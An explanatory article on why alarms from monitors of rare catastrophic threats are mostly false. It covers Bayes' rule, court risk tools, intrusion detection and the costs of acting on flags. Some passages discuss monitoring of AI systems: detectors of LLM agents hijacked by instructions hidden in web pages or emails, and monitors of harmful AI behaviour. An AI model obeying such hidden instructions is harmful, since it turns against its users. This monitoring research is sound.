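# False positives when AI monitors act early to prevent catastrophe

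## What is an AI monitor asked to do, and what counts as a false alarm?

An AI monitor watches people, messages or measurements for signs of a threat. Banks use monitors to check card payments, health agencies to check hospital visits, and AI companies to check what users type to chatbots. Some monitors look for rare events that would do enormous harm, such as a terrorist attack or the release of a dangerous pathogen. They are meant to allow early action, which relies on incomplete evidence and so will sometimes affect people who posed no danger. Statisticians, doctors and security officials have argued for decades about how many of these mistakes are tolerable. Software that can act without waiting for a person also raises the question of who should be allowed to make such mistakes.

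In an invented case, a chatbot user writes on a Monday that the staff of the town water works "will all find out on Friday", then asks how many people work there at night. The company's monitor scores the conversation as risky and raises a flag, the output that marks a case as a possible threat before anyone has acted. A human reviewer sees that earlier in the conversation the user asked for help with a chapter of a thriller, which is reassuring, but also complained of losing a job at the water works. The reviewer could close the file, ask the user a question, suspend the account or make a referral, which is a report about a user that a company sends to the police or another authority. Anything that someone does because of a flag, from asking a question to an arrest or a shutdown, is an intervention. This reviewer suspends the account and makes the referral. Two police officers visit the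 user on Wednesday, look through half a manuscript and leave after an hour, and nothing happens on Friday.

If the user meant no harm, the company can restore their account in a minute, but nobody can undo a police visit that the neighbours watched. Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo an intervention's effects, and how much effort or money that takes. Redress is a procedure that lets a wrongly flagged person get the error corrected. The reviewer also relied, knowingly or not, on an action threshold, which is the probability of a real threat above which a given intervention is worth the harm it may do. The threshold is low for asking the user a question and high for an arrest, so the same flag can justify the question but fall far short of justifying the arrest.

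### Who acts on a flag

The software at the water works was a classifier, a program that gives each case a score or a label. It flagged cases for a person, who decided what to do. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008) studied for the US government whether data analysis could find terrorists. It assumed the same division of labour, with algorithms ranking people and events, and human experts setting the cutoff and checking the selected cases before any action.

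Under this arrangement, the reviewers' time limits how many cases the monitor can usefully flag. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier test in which human reviewers could take only 2% of the cases, and notes that in practice such a budget usually determines the cutoff, rather than a target accuracy. Coarse scores can make the budget impossible to meet. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 5% of harmless cases, any cutoff that flags anything flags at least that 5%, which is too many for reviewers who only have time for 2%.

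An AI agent is a model that can use software tools as well as produce text. With the right tools, it could read the whole conversation, estimate the danger itself, and then block the user or write to the police without a reviewer approving that specific action.

An automated system with standing authority is different again, because people chose its response in advance. A bank, for example, may have its software decline every payment above a certain score. Nobody judges the individual payment, but it is at least clear who wrote the rule and who is responsible for it. Such a system would have suspended the water works account on the score alone, whether or not the user was writing a thriller.

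### The four outcomes

A monitor can err by flagging a harmless case or by staying silent about a dangerous one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), on monitors for the output of large language models, names the two risks false alarm and missed detection, and matches them to the type I and type II errors of statistics. Suppose that a monitor reads 1,000 messages, and that 10 of them come from people who really are preparing an attack. (The share on any real service would be far smaller.)

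| | Real threat (10) | Harmless (990) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag (108)** | 9 correct flags | 99 false alarms |
| **No flag (892)** | 1 missed threat | 891 correctly left alone |

The base rate is the share of real threats among all the cases the monitor watches, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that it flags, here 9 in 10. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 in 990, or 10%. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are real threats, here 9 in 108, or one in twelve. "False alarm" and "false positive" mean the same thing.

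Readers easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. In the table, the false positive rate is 10%, but 92% of flags are false. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, finds the same gap in the tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. When violence is rare, a tool can appear to perform well and still be wrong about most of the defendants it labels high-risk. Pollanen prefers to measure a flag's strength by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. In the table this ratio is 9, so the monitor is nine times as likely to flag a given real threat as a given harmless message. Precision can be calculated from the likelihood ratio and the base rate using Bayes' rule.

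Since precision depends on the base rate, a monitor's precision in a laboratory test is a poor guide to its precision in use. Test designers decide how many dangerous cases to include, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that they include far more than a deployed monitor would encounter.

A more sensitive cutoff catches more threats but also raises more false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* counts a false alarm whenever the monitor goes off at any step of a safe sequence, so a long harmless conversation has more chances to trigger a false alarm than a short one.

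A monitor's precision alone cannot determine whether it is worth having. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* remarks, and people accept them because the inconvenience is small compared with the lives saved. The four outcomes involve different losses, and even a correct flag involves some. In a medical example, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 15 to a disease that doctors detect and treat, since the patient may still do badly and the treatment has its own drawbacks.

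A missed threat includes a real threat that the monitor flagged but nobody acted on. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) recount that two of the 11 September 2001 hijackers were put on a State Department watchlist on 24 August. The FBI treated the search for one of them as routine, assigning it to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and allowing 30 days to open a case.

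### Why "false" is ambiguous

To use the table, someone must be able to sort the real threats from the harmless cases afterwards. That is hard in the water works case. Nothing happened on Friday, and the user may only have been writing a thriller. But the user may also have been serious on Monday and changed their mind by Tuesday, or may have had a plan that the police visit stopped.

A Finnish study suggests how much the number of false alarms depends on the definition. After a school shooting in November 2007, threats to repeat it multiplied. In *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings*, Lindberg, Sailas and Kaltiala-Heino (2012) read the files of 77 teenagers who had gone to psychiatric services over such a threat. They judged that 56 had not gone beyond passive thinking and that 14 had a clear intention. Twenty had made preparations. They found a joke recorded as the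 motive in only three files.

If those 77 referrals are treated as flags, their precision depends heavily on what counts as a real threat. It was 18% if a real threat requires a clear intention, 26% if it requires preparations, and 96% if it includes anything other than a joke. The files left some teenagers' intentions and preparations unclear, and the sample probably held the most worrying of several hundred threats, so none of these figures applies to threats in general. Lindberg and colleagues concluded that such threats always deserve a closer look, but that making one is not the same as committing a homicide.

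Violent thoughts are much more common than violent acts. In *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, 9.9% of 5,726 Chinese school students reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% reported plans, 1.3% preparations and 0.6% an attempt. These figures suggest that even a monitor that detected murderous thoughts perfectly would mostly flag people who go no further, though a survey of this kind cannot show who changed their mind or why.

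Prevention can also make accurate warnings look like false alarms. Medical researchers have studied this problem closely because their warnings are meant to be acted on. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the fall. Auditors who later compare predictions with outcomes will then conclude that the software exaggerated the risk, especially if the treatment works well.

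*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reproduced the effect in a simulation. It took a published model that runs on patient records and assumed that doctors treated some of the flagged patients who had in fact gone untreated, and that treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy dropped sharply, although the model itself had not changed. A hospital that read the drop as a sign the model was failing might scrap a system that was saving lives.

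*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes the logic behind this difficulty and calls it the prophet's dilemma. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 wave exceeds one half, and distancing always works. No single forecast can be right, because one above one half leads officials to prevent the wave, while at one half or below they don't act and the wave arrives. The forecaster can avoid the problem by making two forecasts, one for what will happen if officials act and one for what will happen if they don't.

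We can define "false alarm" the same way. A flag is false if no harm would have followed had nobody acted on it. By this definition, the flag on the user who dropped the plan unprompted on Tuesday was a false alarm, and the flag on the user whom the police stopped was not. The definition doesn't settle whether the reviewer acted reasonably, because on Monday the reviewer could only estimate a probability and could sensibly decide to act against someone who turned out to be harmless.

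Nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention, though, so a monitor's defenders can claim success whenever nothing happens. Researchers can sometimes estimate what an intervention prevented. Pollanen cites research by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang on American courts, where some judges are stricter than others and defendants are assigned to them largely by chance. By comparing similar defendants whom different judges held or released, they found that releasing the borderline ones raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. Detention had prevented some violence, but most of these defendants would not have committed any. Hospitals can randomly assign wards to use a warning system or do without it, as Balcarcel and colleagues recommend, but nobody could run that experiment on threats of mass murder.

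An intervention can also make a bad prediction look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its blood-oxygenating machine for patients with a predicted chance above 10%, so this patient dies without it, and the death counts in the model's favour. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows formally that a model can harm patients in this way and still appear to separate high risks from low ones well. In security work, the equivalent would be a harmless person who became hostile because of a wrongful accusation.

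### What older warning systems can and cannot show

AI monitors that look for catastrophic threats are too new to have much of a record, but the older practices of biosurveillance, terrorism watchlists and fraud detection have one. Biosurveillance monitors health and environmental data for outbreaks and biological attacks, terrorism watchlists single out people for extra checks or refusal, and fraud detection scores payments and accounts. In all three, institutions have had to act on flags that were mostly false, harming the people and places concerned, and some of the consequences are documented.

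The comparison is weakest on accuracy. Jonas of IBM and Harper of the Cato Institute observed that fraud models learn from many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist incidents happen once or twice every few years and are planned and carried out differently each time. The National Research Council knew of no correctly labelled data set of both terrorists and ordinary people. It contrasted this with baggage screening, where an inspector can open the bag and see what is inside. Without known cases to learn from, a monitor can only look for unusual behaviour, and ordinary people behave unusually all the time. The more aspects of a person's life it considers together, the more unusual that person will seem.

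Missed threats are also harder to count than false alarms. An agency can investigate a sample of the people it flagged and see how many were of real interest. To estimate how many threats it missed, it would have to search the enormous population it did not flag. And people who plan attacks can study a monitor and change their habits to avoid it.

The consequences of an error also differ. The security writer Schneier points out in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that a false alarm about a credit card usually results in a phone call to the cardholder. Jonas and Harper note that more than 90% of the households on a well-targeted marketing list will buy nothing, which hardly matters when each mistake wastes about a dollar of postage. The same error rate in a terrorism investigation would put innocent people under surveillance and take investigators away from real leads.

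For these reasons, the older systems are better evidence of how institutions handle doubtful flags than of how accurate a catastrophe monitor could be. Catastrophes are even rarer than terrorist attacks, and for some, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, there may be no past case to learn from. Even a complete record of earlier attacks would cover only methods that someone has already tried. A bank that misses a fraud takes the loss, adds the case to its data and adjusts the cutoff. A large enough catastrophe may leave no chance to correct the cutoff, so the people who set it would have to get it roughly right before the first real case.

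## Why are most alarms about rare threats false?

Most alarms about rare threats are false because harmless cases vastly outnumber real threats. A monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless people will raise a million false alarms in a population of a billion. If that population also includes a hundred dangerous people and the monitor flags them all, there will still be 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

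Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect is. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of one in five, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a case is a real threat before the monitor checks it, and the posterior odds are the odds after the monitor flags it. The rule follows from counting flags. If the base rate is π, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate q, then correct flags make up a share π × s of all cases and false alarms a share (1 − π) × q. Dividing the first share by the second gives π/(1 − π) × s/q, which is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For the 1,000 messages in the earlier table, the prior odds were 1 to 99 and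 the likelihood ratio was 9, so the posterior odds were 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. This matches the table's precision of one in twelve.

### A hundred plotters among a billion accounts

Suppose a company monitors 1 billion accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning a mass killing. Its monitor flags 99% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. That produces 99 correct flags and about 1 million false ones, so roughly one flag in 10,000 is correct.

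Before a flag, the odds that an account belongs to a plotter are 1 to 10 million. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 99% divided by 0.1%, or 990, and raises them to about 1 to 10,100. The flag is strong evidence, but plotters are so rare that the account's owner is still almost certainly harmless.

A flag would have an even chance of being right only if the likelihood ratio were near 10 million. At the same sensitivity, the monitor could then flag only about one harmless account in 10 million. Better sensitivity would barely help, because catching every plotter would add just one correct flag to the 99.

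The company also would not know how many plotters there were. If there were only 10 instead of 100, about one flag in 100,000 would be right, even with the same monitor.

### How strong a flag would have to be

Pollanen rearranged Bayes' rule to find the likelihood ratio a tool needs to reach a given precision. If the base rate is π and the desired precision is α, the likelihood ratio must be at least α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π. The likelihood ratios below for base rates of 1% to 10% are Pollanen's, and the last column applies the same formula to the billion accounts.

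| Precision wanted | Base rate 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 | 3.3 million |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 | 10 million |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 | 30 million |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 | 90 million |

In most American jurisdictions, police rearrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a high-risk label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of 2 to 6. COMPAS, a risk score that courts use, is one of the few with public data. Its high-risk label for violence had a likelihood ratio of 4.3 in the records of 4,743 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The label was right 47% of the time, but violent reoffending was defined broadly in those records and had a base rate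 of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, the same label would be right 12% of the time.

People often respond to disappointing results by recalibrating the tool, which means rescaling its scores so that the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a tool gave a 60% risk to defendants of whom 12% reoffended, recalibration would correct the 60% to 12%. A judge who saw the corrected figure might well decide differently. But the tool would still rank the defendants in the same order, so any cutoff on the new scale would select the same people as some cutoff on the old one, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate. Pollanen proves that the likelihood ratio also stays the same.

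A stricter cutoff can raise the likelihood ratio, but it misses more real cases. Pollanen concludes that if the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely used of the newer court tools, had a cutoff strict enough for 50% precision at a 3% base rate, it would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to commit violence.

### The same problem in computer security

Security engineers met this problem when they began to search computer logs for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes an imaginary office with a few dozen users whose machines write a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about 10 records, would account for 20 of those records. If every 10 records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are break-ins. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught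 every break-in could flag only one harmless event in 100,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson doubted that anyone would still be reading the alarms by then. There were no experiments on security staff, but studies in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

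Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the best false alarm rates had improved only about tenfold, while the volume of data had grown by much more. Erbacher calculated that a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.37%, close to the best then reported, would raise about 440,000 false alarms an hour on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. If each analyst checked 12 alarms an hour, checking them all would take about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The number is so high partly because Erbacher counted individual packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Erbacher acknowledges that a detector that judged whole sessions would raise far fewer alarms.

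Detecting hijacked AI agents is a new version of the task. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that it reads. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for hijackings in the record of an agent's actions. One detector ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. Its likelihood ratio would be about 4, close to that of COMPAS.

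This problem tends not to show up in published tests of such detectors. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. A ranking measure, such as the 88%, doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is the same whether attacks are common or rare.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour by AI models, does adjust for the base rate. It assumes a base rate of 8% and sets two conditions: at least 70% of alarms must be correct, and the monitor must miss no more than a quarter of harmful cases. By Pollanen's formula, the first condition requires a likelihood ratio of about 27. None of the monitors met both conditions, even though the assumed base rate is hundreds of thousands of times that of the plotters.

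### Why more data can make it worse

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that a monitor can still raise mostly false alarms even if it collects more information about each person and flags only those who match many warning signs. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 attributes, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on any one of them, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

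The system raises an alarm when a person matches any 15 of the 1,000 attributes. An innocent person matches five on average by luck, and about one in 4,400 matches 15 or more, which makes about 226 false alarms in a city of a million innocent people. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular attributes, chosen in advance, is only about 3 in 10^35, but there are an enormous number of ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000.

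By the same calculation, requiring 20 matches instead of 15 would cut the expected number of false alarms in the city from 226 to less than one. But a real plotter might not match 20 patterns, and the estimate assumes that matches are independent. Someone who works night shifts near a suspicious address will match on location, travel times and phone activity at once. Such correlations leave the average number of matches unchanged but make very high counts more common. By Pollanen's rough estimate, if habits persist for about a month, a year of daily observations amounts to only about six independent ones.

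The cutoff also has to rise as the system checks more attributes. Pollanen gives the example of a border system that starts with 100 attributes, a 1% chance of a match on each, and a cutoff of five matches. If the number of attributes grows by half each year, then after four years the average innocent traveller will have about five matches by chance, and more than half of innocent travellers will reach that cutoff.

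DNA databases avoid this problem because the probability of a chance match between two full profiles is on the order of one in a trillion. If police searched a database of a million profiles, they would get a chance match about once in every million searches. A DNA match can therefore be strong evidence even when the police had no earlier reason to suspect the person.

Extra data also affects some people more than others. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people each, under a system that checks 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least three. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute in the first neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the second, which the authorities watch more closely. The first gets about 1,400 false alarms and the second about 32,300, so quadrupling the chance of matching each attribute leads to 23 times as many false alarms.

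In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen shows that this also limits precision. He models two groups, in each of which 3% of people will commit a violent offence, and a tool that counts ten risk markers, such as earlier arrests. The tool detects 62.4% of the future offenders in both groups. Among people who will not commit a violent offence, each marker appears in 15% of the less-policed group and 35% of the more-policed group, because police stop and arrest the second group more often. A high-risk label is right 64% of the time in the first group and 11% in the second. A stricter cutoff for the second group can reduce its false alarms, but under the model's assumptions the highest precision achievable for that group is still lower than for the first.

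These figures come from a simplified model, not from measurements. Future offenders in the more-policed group would probably collect more markers too, which would help the tool detect them. When Pollanen allowed for this, the gap in precision narrowed only from sixfold to about fivefold. In the Broward County data, which fit the pattern, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high. The data do not show how much of that difference was due to policing.

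### A second and a third check

More checks can help when a single stronger one is unavailable. Suppose the company runs a second check on the million flagged accounts, again with 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate, and then a third on the accounts the second one flags. Each added check multiplies the odds that a flagged account is a real threat by 990.

| | Plotters still flagged | Harmless accounts still flagged | Precision |
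|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Two checks | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Three checks | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Three good checks would solve the problem almost completely, but they would miss three plotters. The table's figures are correct only if the checks make their errors independently. The second check can wrongly flag only 0.1% of the harmless people whom the first one wrongly flagged, and those are the harmless people who look most like plotters. Any check that reads the same conversation would probably flag the thriller writer from the water works case again. A check on different evidence, such as whether the user had bought anything the plan would need, would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

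AI models used to check one another share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared their errors. Across ten judges, built from five small open models with two kinds of prompt, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. Together, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

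Judging responses is different from detecting plotters, but a similar correlation between the company's checks would greatly change the table's results. If two checks have the same low false positive rate, a correlation of 0.21 means the second repeats about 21% of the first one's false alarms. The company would have about 210,000 harmless accounts still flagged after two checks, instead of 1,000, and precision would be 0.05% instead of 9%.

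Buying the second check from another company may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between leading models was about the same across providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). It was much lower, 0.07, between a leading model and a small open one. Even a correlation that low would leave about 70,000 harmless accounts still flagged after the second check.

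*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which human reviewers who rarely see a real case become more likely to answer "no" and so miss more of the real ones. Reviewers who all work through the same stream of mostly harmless cases can develop this bias together, so a second reviewer may well miss the same plotter the first one missed.

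Shared errors have the benefit that repeated monitoring wrongly flags fewer people, because it keeps flagging the same ones. In 2003 a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, criticised a proposed American system for finding terrorists in everyday records. It calculated that a 0.1% error rate, applied monthly to the whole population, could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, pointed out that this figure assumes new errors each month. If the system repeated its errors, the total could be as low as a tenth of that, but the same people would repeatedly come under suspicion.

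### Starting from better odds

Jensen and colleagues had a broader objection to arguments of this kind. They wrote that critics imagined a system that judges each person separately, once, with a yes or a no. Real investigators follow connections between people and look more closely as suspicion grows. Jensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of five people, where 2% of the groups were terrorist cells. Each person had links to others, half of them within their own group. A first pass gave everyone a score, and a second averaged each person's score with those of their contacts. Innocent people who scored high by chance usually had low-scoring contacts, so averaging lowered their scores. At every cutoff, the second pass separated terrorists from innocent people better than the first.

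The method could also work with less data. Another version collected links only for the 2% of people with the highest first scores and for those around them. It was still moderately accurate with complete records on only about 10% of the population.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledged the method's limits. It is almost no help against someone who acts alone, and terrorists could avoid contact with one another or create misleading links. It also fails if the first pass makes the same mistake about a whole group, such as a family with unusual travel habits, because each member's high score then seems to confirm the others'. One person in 50 in the simulation was a terrorist, so the simulation cannot show that the method would work if only one in 10 million were.

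A specific tip can do more, because it changes the prior odds. Suppose a credible informant tells the company that one of 1,000 particular accounts belongs to a plotter. The prior odds are now 1 to 999, and the monitor that raised 10,000 false alarms for every correct one is right about half the time when it flags one of these accounts. Screening every airline passenger or every account gives up this advantage. Under Bayes' rule, though, a tip is another flag with its own likelihood ratio, which can be quite small if the informant is malicious or mistaken.

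Low precision may also be acceptable if the next step takes little money or time and does little harm. In the billion-account example, the company must check about 10,100 flags for each plotter it finds. If an automated second check costs one cent, that comes to about $100 per plotter, which almost anyone would pay. If an investigator spends an hour on each flag, finding one plotter takes about five years of full-time work. If police raid a home over each flag, they will raid about 10,000 innocent households for every plotter they catch. Each of these steps has its own action threshold. Pollanen limits his conclusion to decisions that need high confidence about an individual, such as detention, and does not rule out predictive tools for milder measures.

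### How anyone learns the error rates

In the example, the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate were given. In practice the company would have to measure them, and for rare threats the false positive rate is much easier to measure than the sensitivity.

Once a monitor is in use, its false positive rate is easy to estimate, because nearly every flag is false. If it flags 1 million of a billion accounts, the rate cannot be much above 0.1%, however many plotters there are. Before launch, the company has to rely on a sample of harmless cases. Even if the monitor raises no false alarms in n of them, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n. A monitor with a false positive rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of raising none, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

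Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 10,000 harmless accounts could still have a false positive rate of 0.03%, which would produce 300,000 false alarms among a billion accounts. For an alarm to have an even chance of being right, the rate would have to be about one in 10 million. To support that rate, the company would need to test 30 million harmless cases without a false alarm.

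The test cases also have to resemble the real ones. Abbasi and colleagues included harmless sessions that looked suspicious, and found that varying only the share of these sessions moved the detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because there are so few real threats to test on. By the same rule of three, a monitor that catches all 30 attacks in a test could still miss about 10% of such attacks. According to *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failures of AI systems, measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million runs of ordinary random testing. Older shortcuts break a rare failure into a series of more common steps, but experts have to work out what those steps are.

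For catastrophes, nearly all the test cases must be simulated, and a monitor may learn to recognise the simulation. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one set of artificial attacks and tested them on recorded agent sessions from another benchmark. None did better than chance, though one type was almost perfect when trained and tested on the second benchmark. A monitoring tool they had trained on neither set did much better, so the failure was not inevitable. Still, a monitor that catches 99% of simulated plots may not catch 99% of real ones.

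Searching for missed threats would not help much either. One plotter remains among some 999 million unflagged accounts, and if the company investigated a million of those at random, it would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the plotter.

Even the threats a monitor catches may be impossible to count, because an intervention can hide what would otherwise have happened, as the police visit did in the water works case. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime while free. Something similar happens when a company suspends the accounts that worry its reviewers most. Only the flags they thought less serious can then be checked, and the precision of those flags will probably be lower than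 the precision of all flags.

Critics could say that this weakens Pollanen's argument too, since his base rates of violence come from defendants whom judges released. If the detained defendants are more dangerous, the true rates are higher and high-risk labels are right more often. Pollanen replies that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would still leave the required likelihood ratio at about 16, well above what the tools reach. He also argues that if the detained defendants are much more dangerous, judges must already be able to identify them without the tool. This second reply is weaker because many judges had the tool's score when they decided.

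Experts can try to estimate what would have happened without an intervention. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they could have recovered. It checks the prediction model against actual outcomes where they are known, and against doctors' judgments for the other patients. A company could similarly ask investigators what would have happened if it had not suspended each account. Their answers would be informed guesses, and for plots of mass murder they would have very few known outcomes against which to check their judgment.

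## How should the cost of a false alarm be weighed against a missed threat?

Even a company that knows how likely a flag is to be right must decide whether that is likely enough to act on. The answer depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed threat.

Let p be the probability that a flagged case is a real threat. Acting on a real threat brings a net benefit, B. Acting on a harmless case does harm, C, which is the cost of a false alarm. On average, then, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger than the loss when

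p > C/(B + C)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If C is 1 and B is 99, the threshold is 1%. A company that acted on 100 flags, only one of them a real threat, would do 99 units of harm to people who posed no threat and 99 units of good by stopping the one who did, so it would break even.

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so the company doesn't have to put either into money. It should act when the odds of a real threat are better than C to B. After one flag in the billion-account example, those odds were about 1 to 10,100, so acting on that flag alone would be justified only if B were more than 10,100 times C.

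B is usually smaller than the harm of the attack, because interventions can fail and can do harm even when the threat is real. In the earlier medical example, treatment cuts the loss from a disease from 95 to 15, so B is 80. C is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. An unreliable intervention needs stronger evidence. If the intervention with a 1% threshold worked only a tenth as well, B would fall to 9.9 and the threshold would rise to about 9%.

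### A threshold for each intervention

The reviewer in the water works case had several options, each with its own C and B. The figures below are invented, based on the assumption that more forceful interventions stop more attacks but do far more harm to a user who was only writing a thriller.

| Intervention | C | B | Better than doing nothing if p is above | Best of the four if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
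| Ask the user a question | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1% |
| Suspend the account | 10 | 190 | 5% | 9% |
| Send police to visit | 100 | 900 | 10% | 11% |
| Arrest the user | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

The thresholds are too far apart for a single alarm level, such as "high risk", to guide all four decisions. The last column matters because doing nothing is rarely the only alternative. An arrest is better than doing nothing when p is above 50%. But a police visit brings nine-tenths of the benefit of an arrest and does a tenth of the harm, so an arrest is better than a visit only when p is above 90%. An agency that compares an arrest only with doing nothing will therefore arrest too many people. The milder steps may also produce evidence that changes p before anyone has to consider the harsher ones. C is lower for any step that the company can undo.

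### What a false alarm costs

The most obvious part of C is the harm to the person flagged. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure this harm for people whom American courts jail before trial to prevent crime. They asked survey respondents to imagine themselves spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime, and to compare the two. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. People who had been in jail or had been crime victims gave similar answers.

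In one study of COMPAS, the risk score discussed above, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Some violent crimes never lead to an arrest, so preventing one crime may require jailing fewer than forty, but the number would have to be far lower to change the conclusion.

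The threshold depends on whose suffering counts. Stevenson and Mayson read American law as requiring courts to count the harm to every detainee in full, including those who would have offended. If a month in jail is as bad as the assault it prevents, B is zero and the threshold is 100%. Under the same assumption, a court that ignored the harm to would-be offenders would have a B equal to C and a threshold of 50%. A risk of 2.5% is far below both thresholds. But these thresholds are for ordinary crimes, and if the crime were a thousand times as bad as a month in jail, the threshold would fall to 0.1% even with every detainee's suffering counted.

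Detention can also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024), written for an advocacy group that opposes mass incarceration, cites evidence that even one day in jail disrupts people's work and that detention makes later crime more likely. If so, courts should add the additional crimes to C and subtract them from B.

False alarms also use up investigators' time. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of research in intensive care, reports that responding to alarms takes 35% of a nurse's working time, although 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. An hour spent on a false alarm does much more harm when a real threat is waiting in the queue than on a quiet day, so C rises with the number of flags.

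False alarms can also harm people whom nobody suspected. If the town had closed its water works that Friday because the monitor flagged a thriller, thousands of households would have gone without water.

People may also change what they read, write or say because they expect someone to be watching, which researchers call a chilling effect. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views fell immediately after the disclosures, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that Google searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

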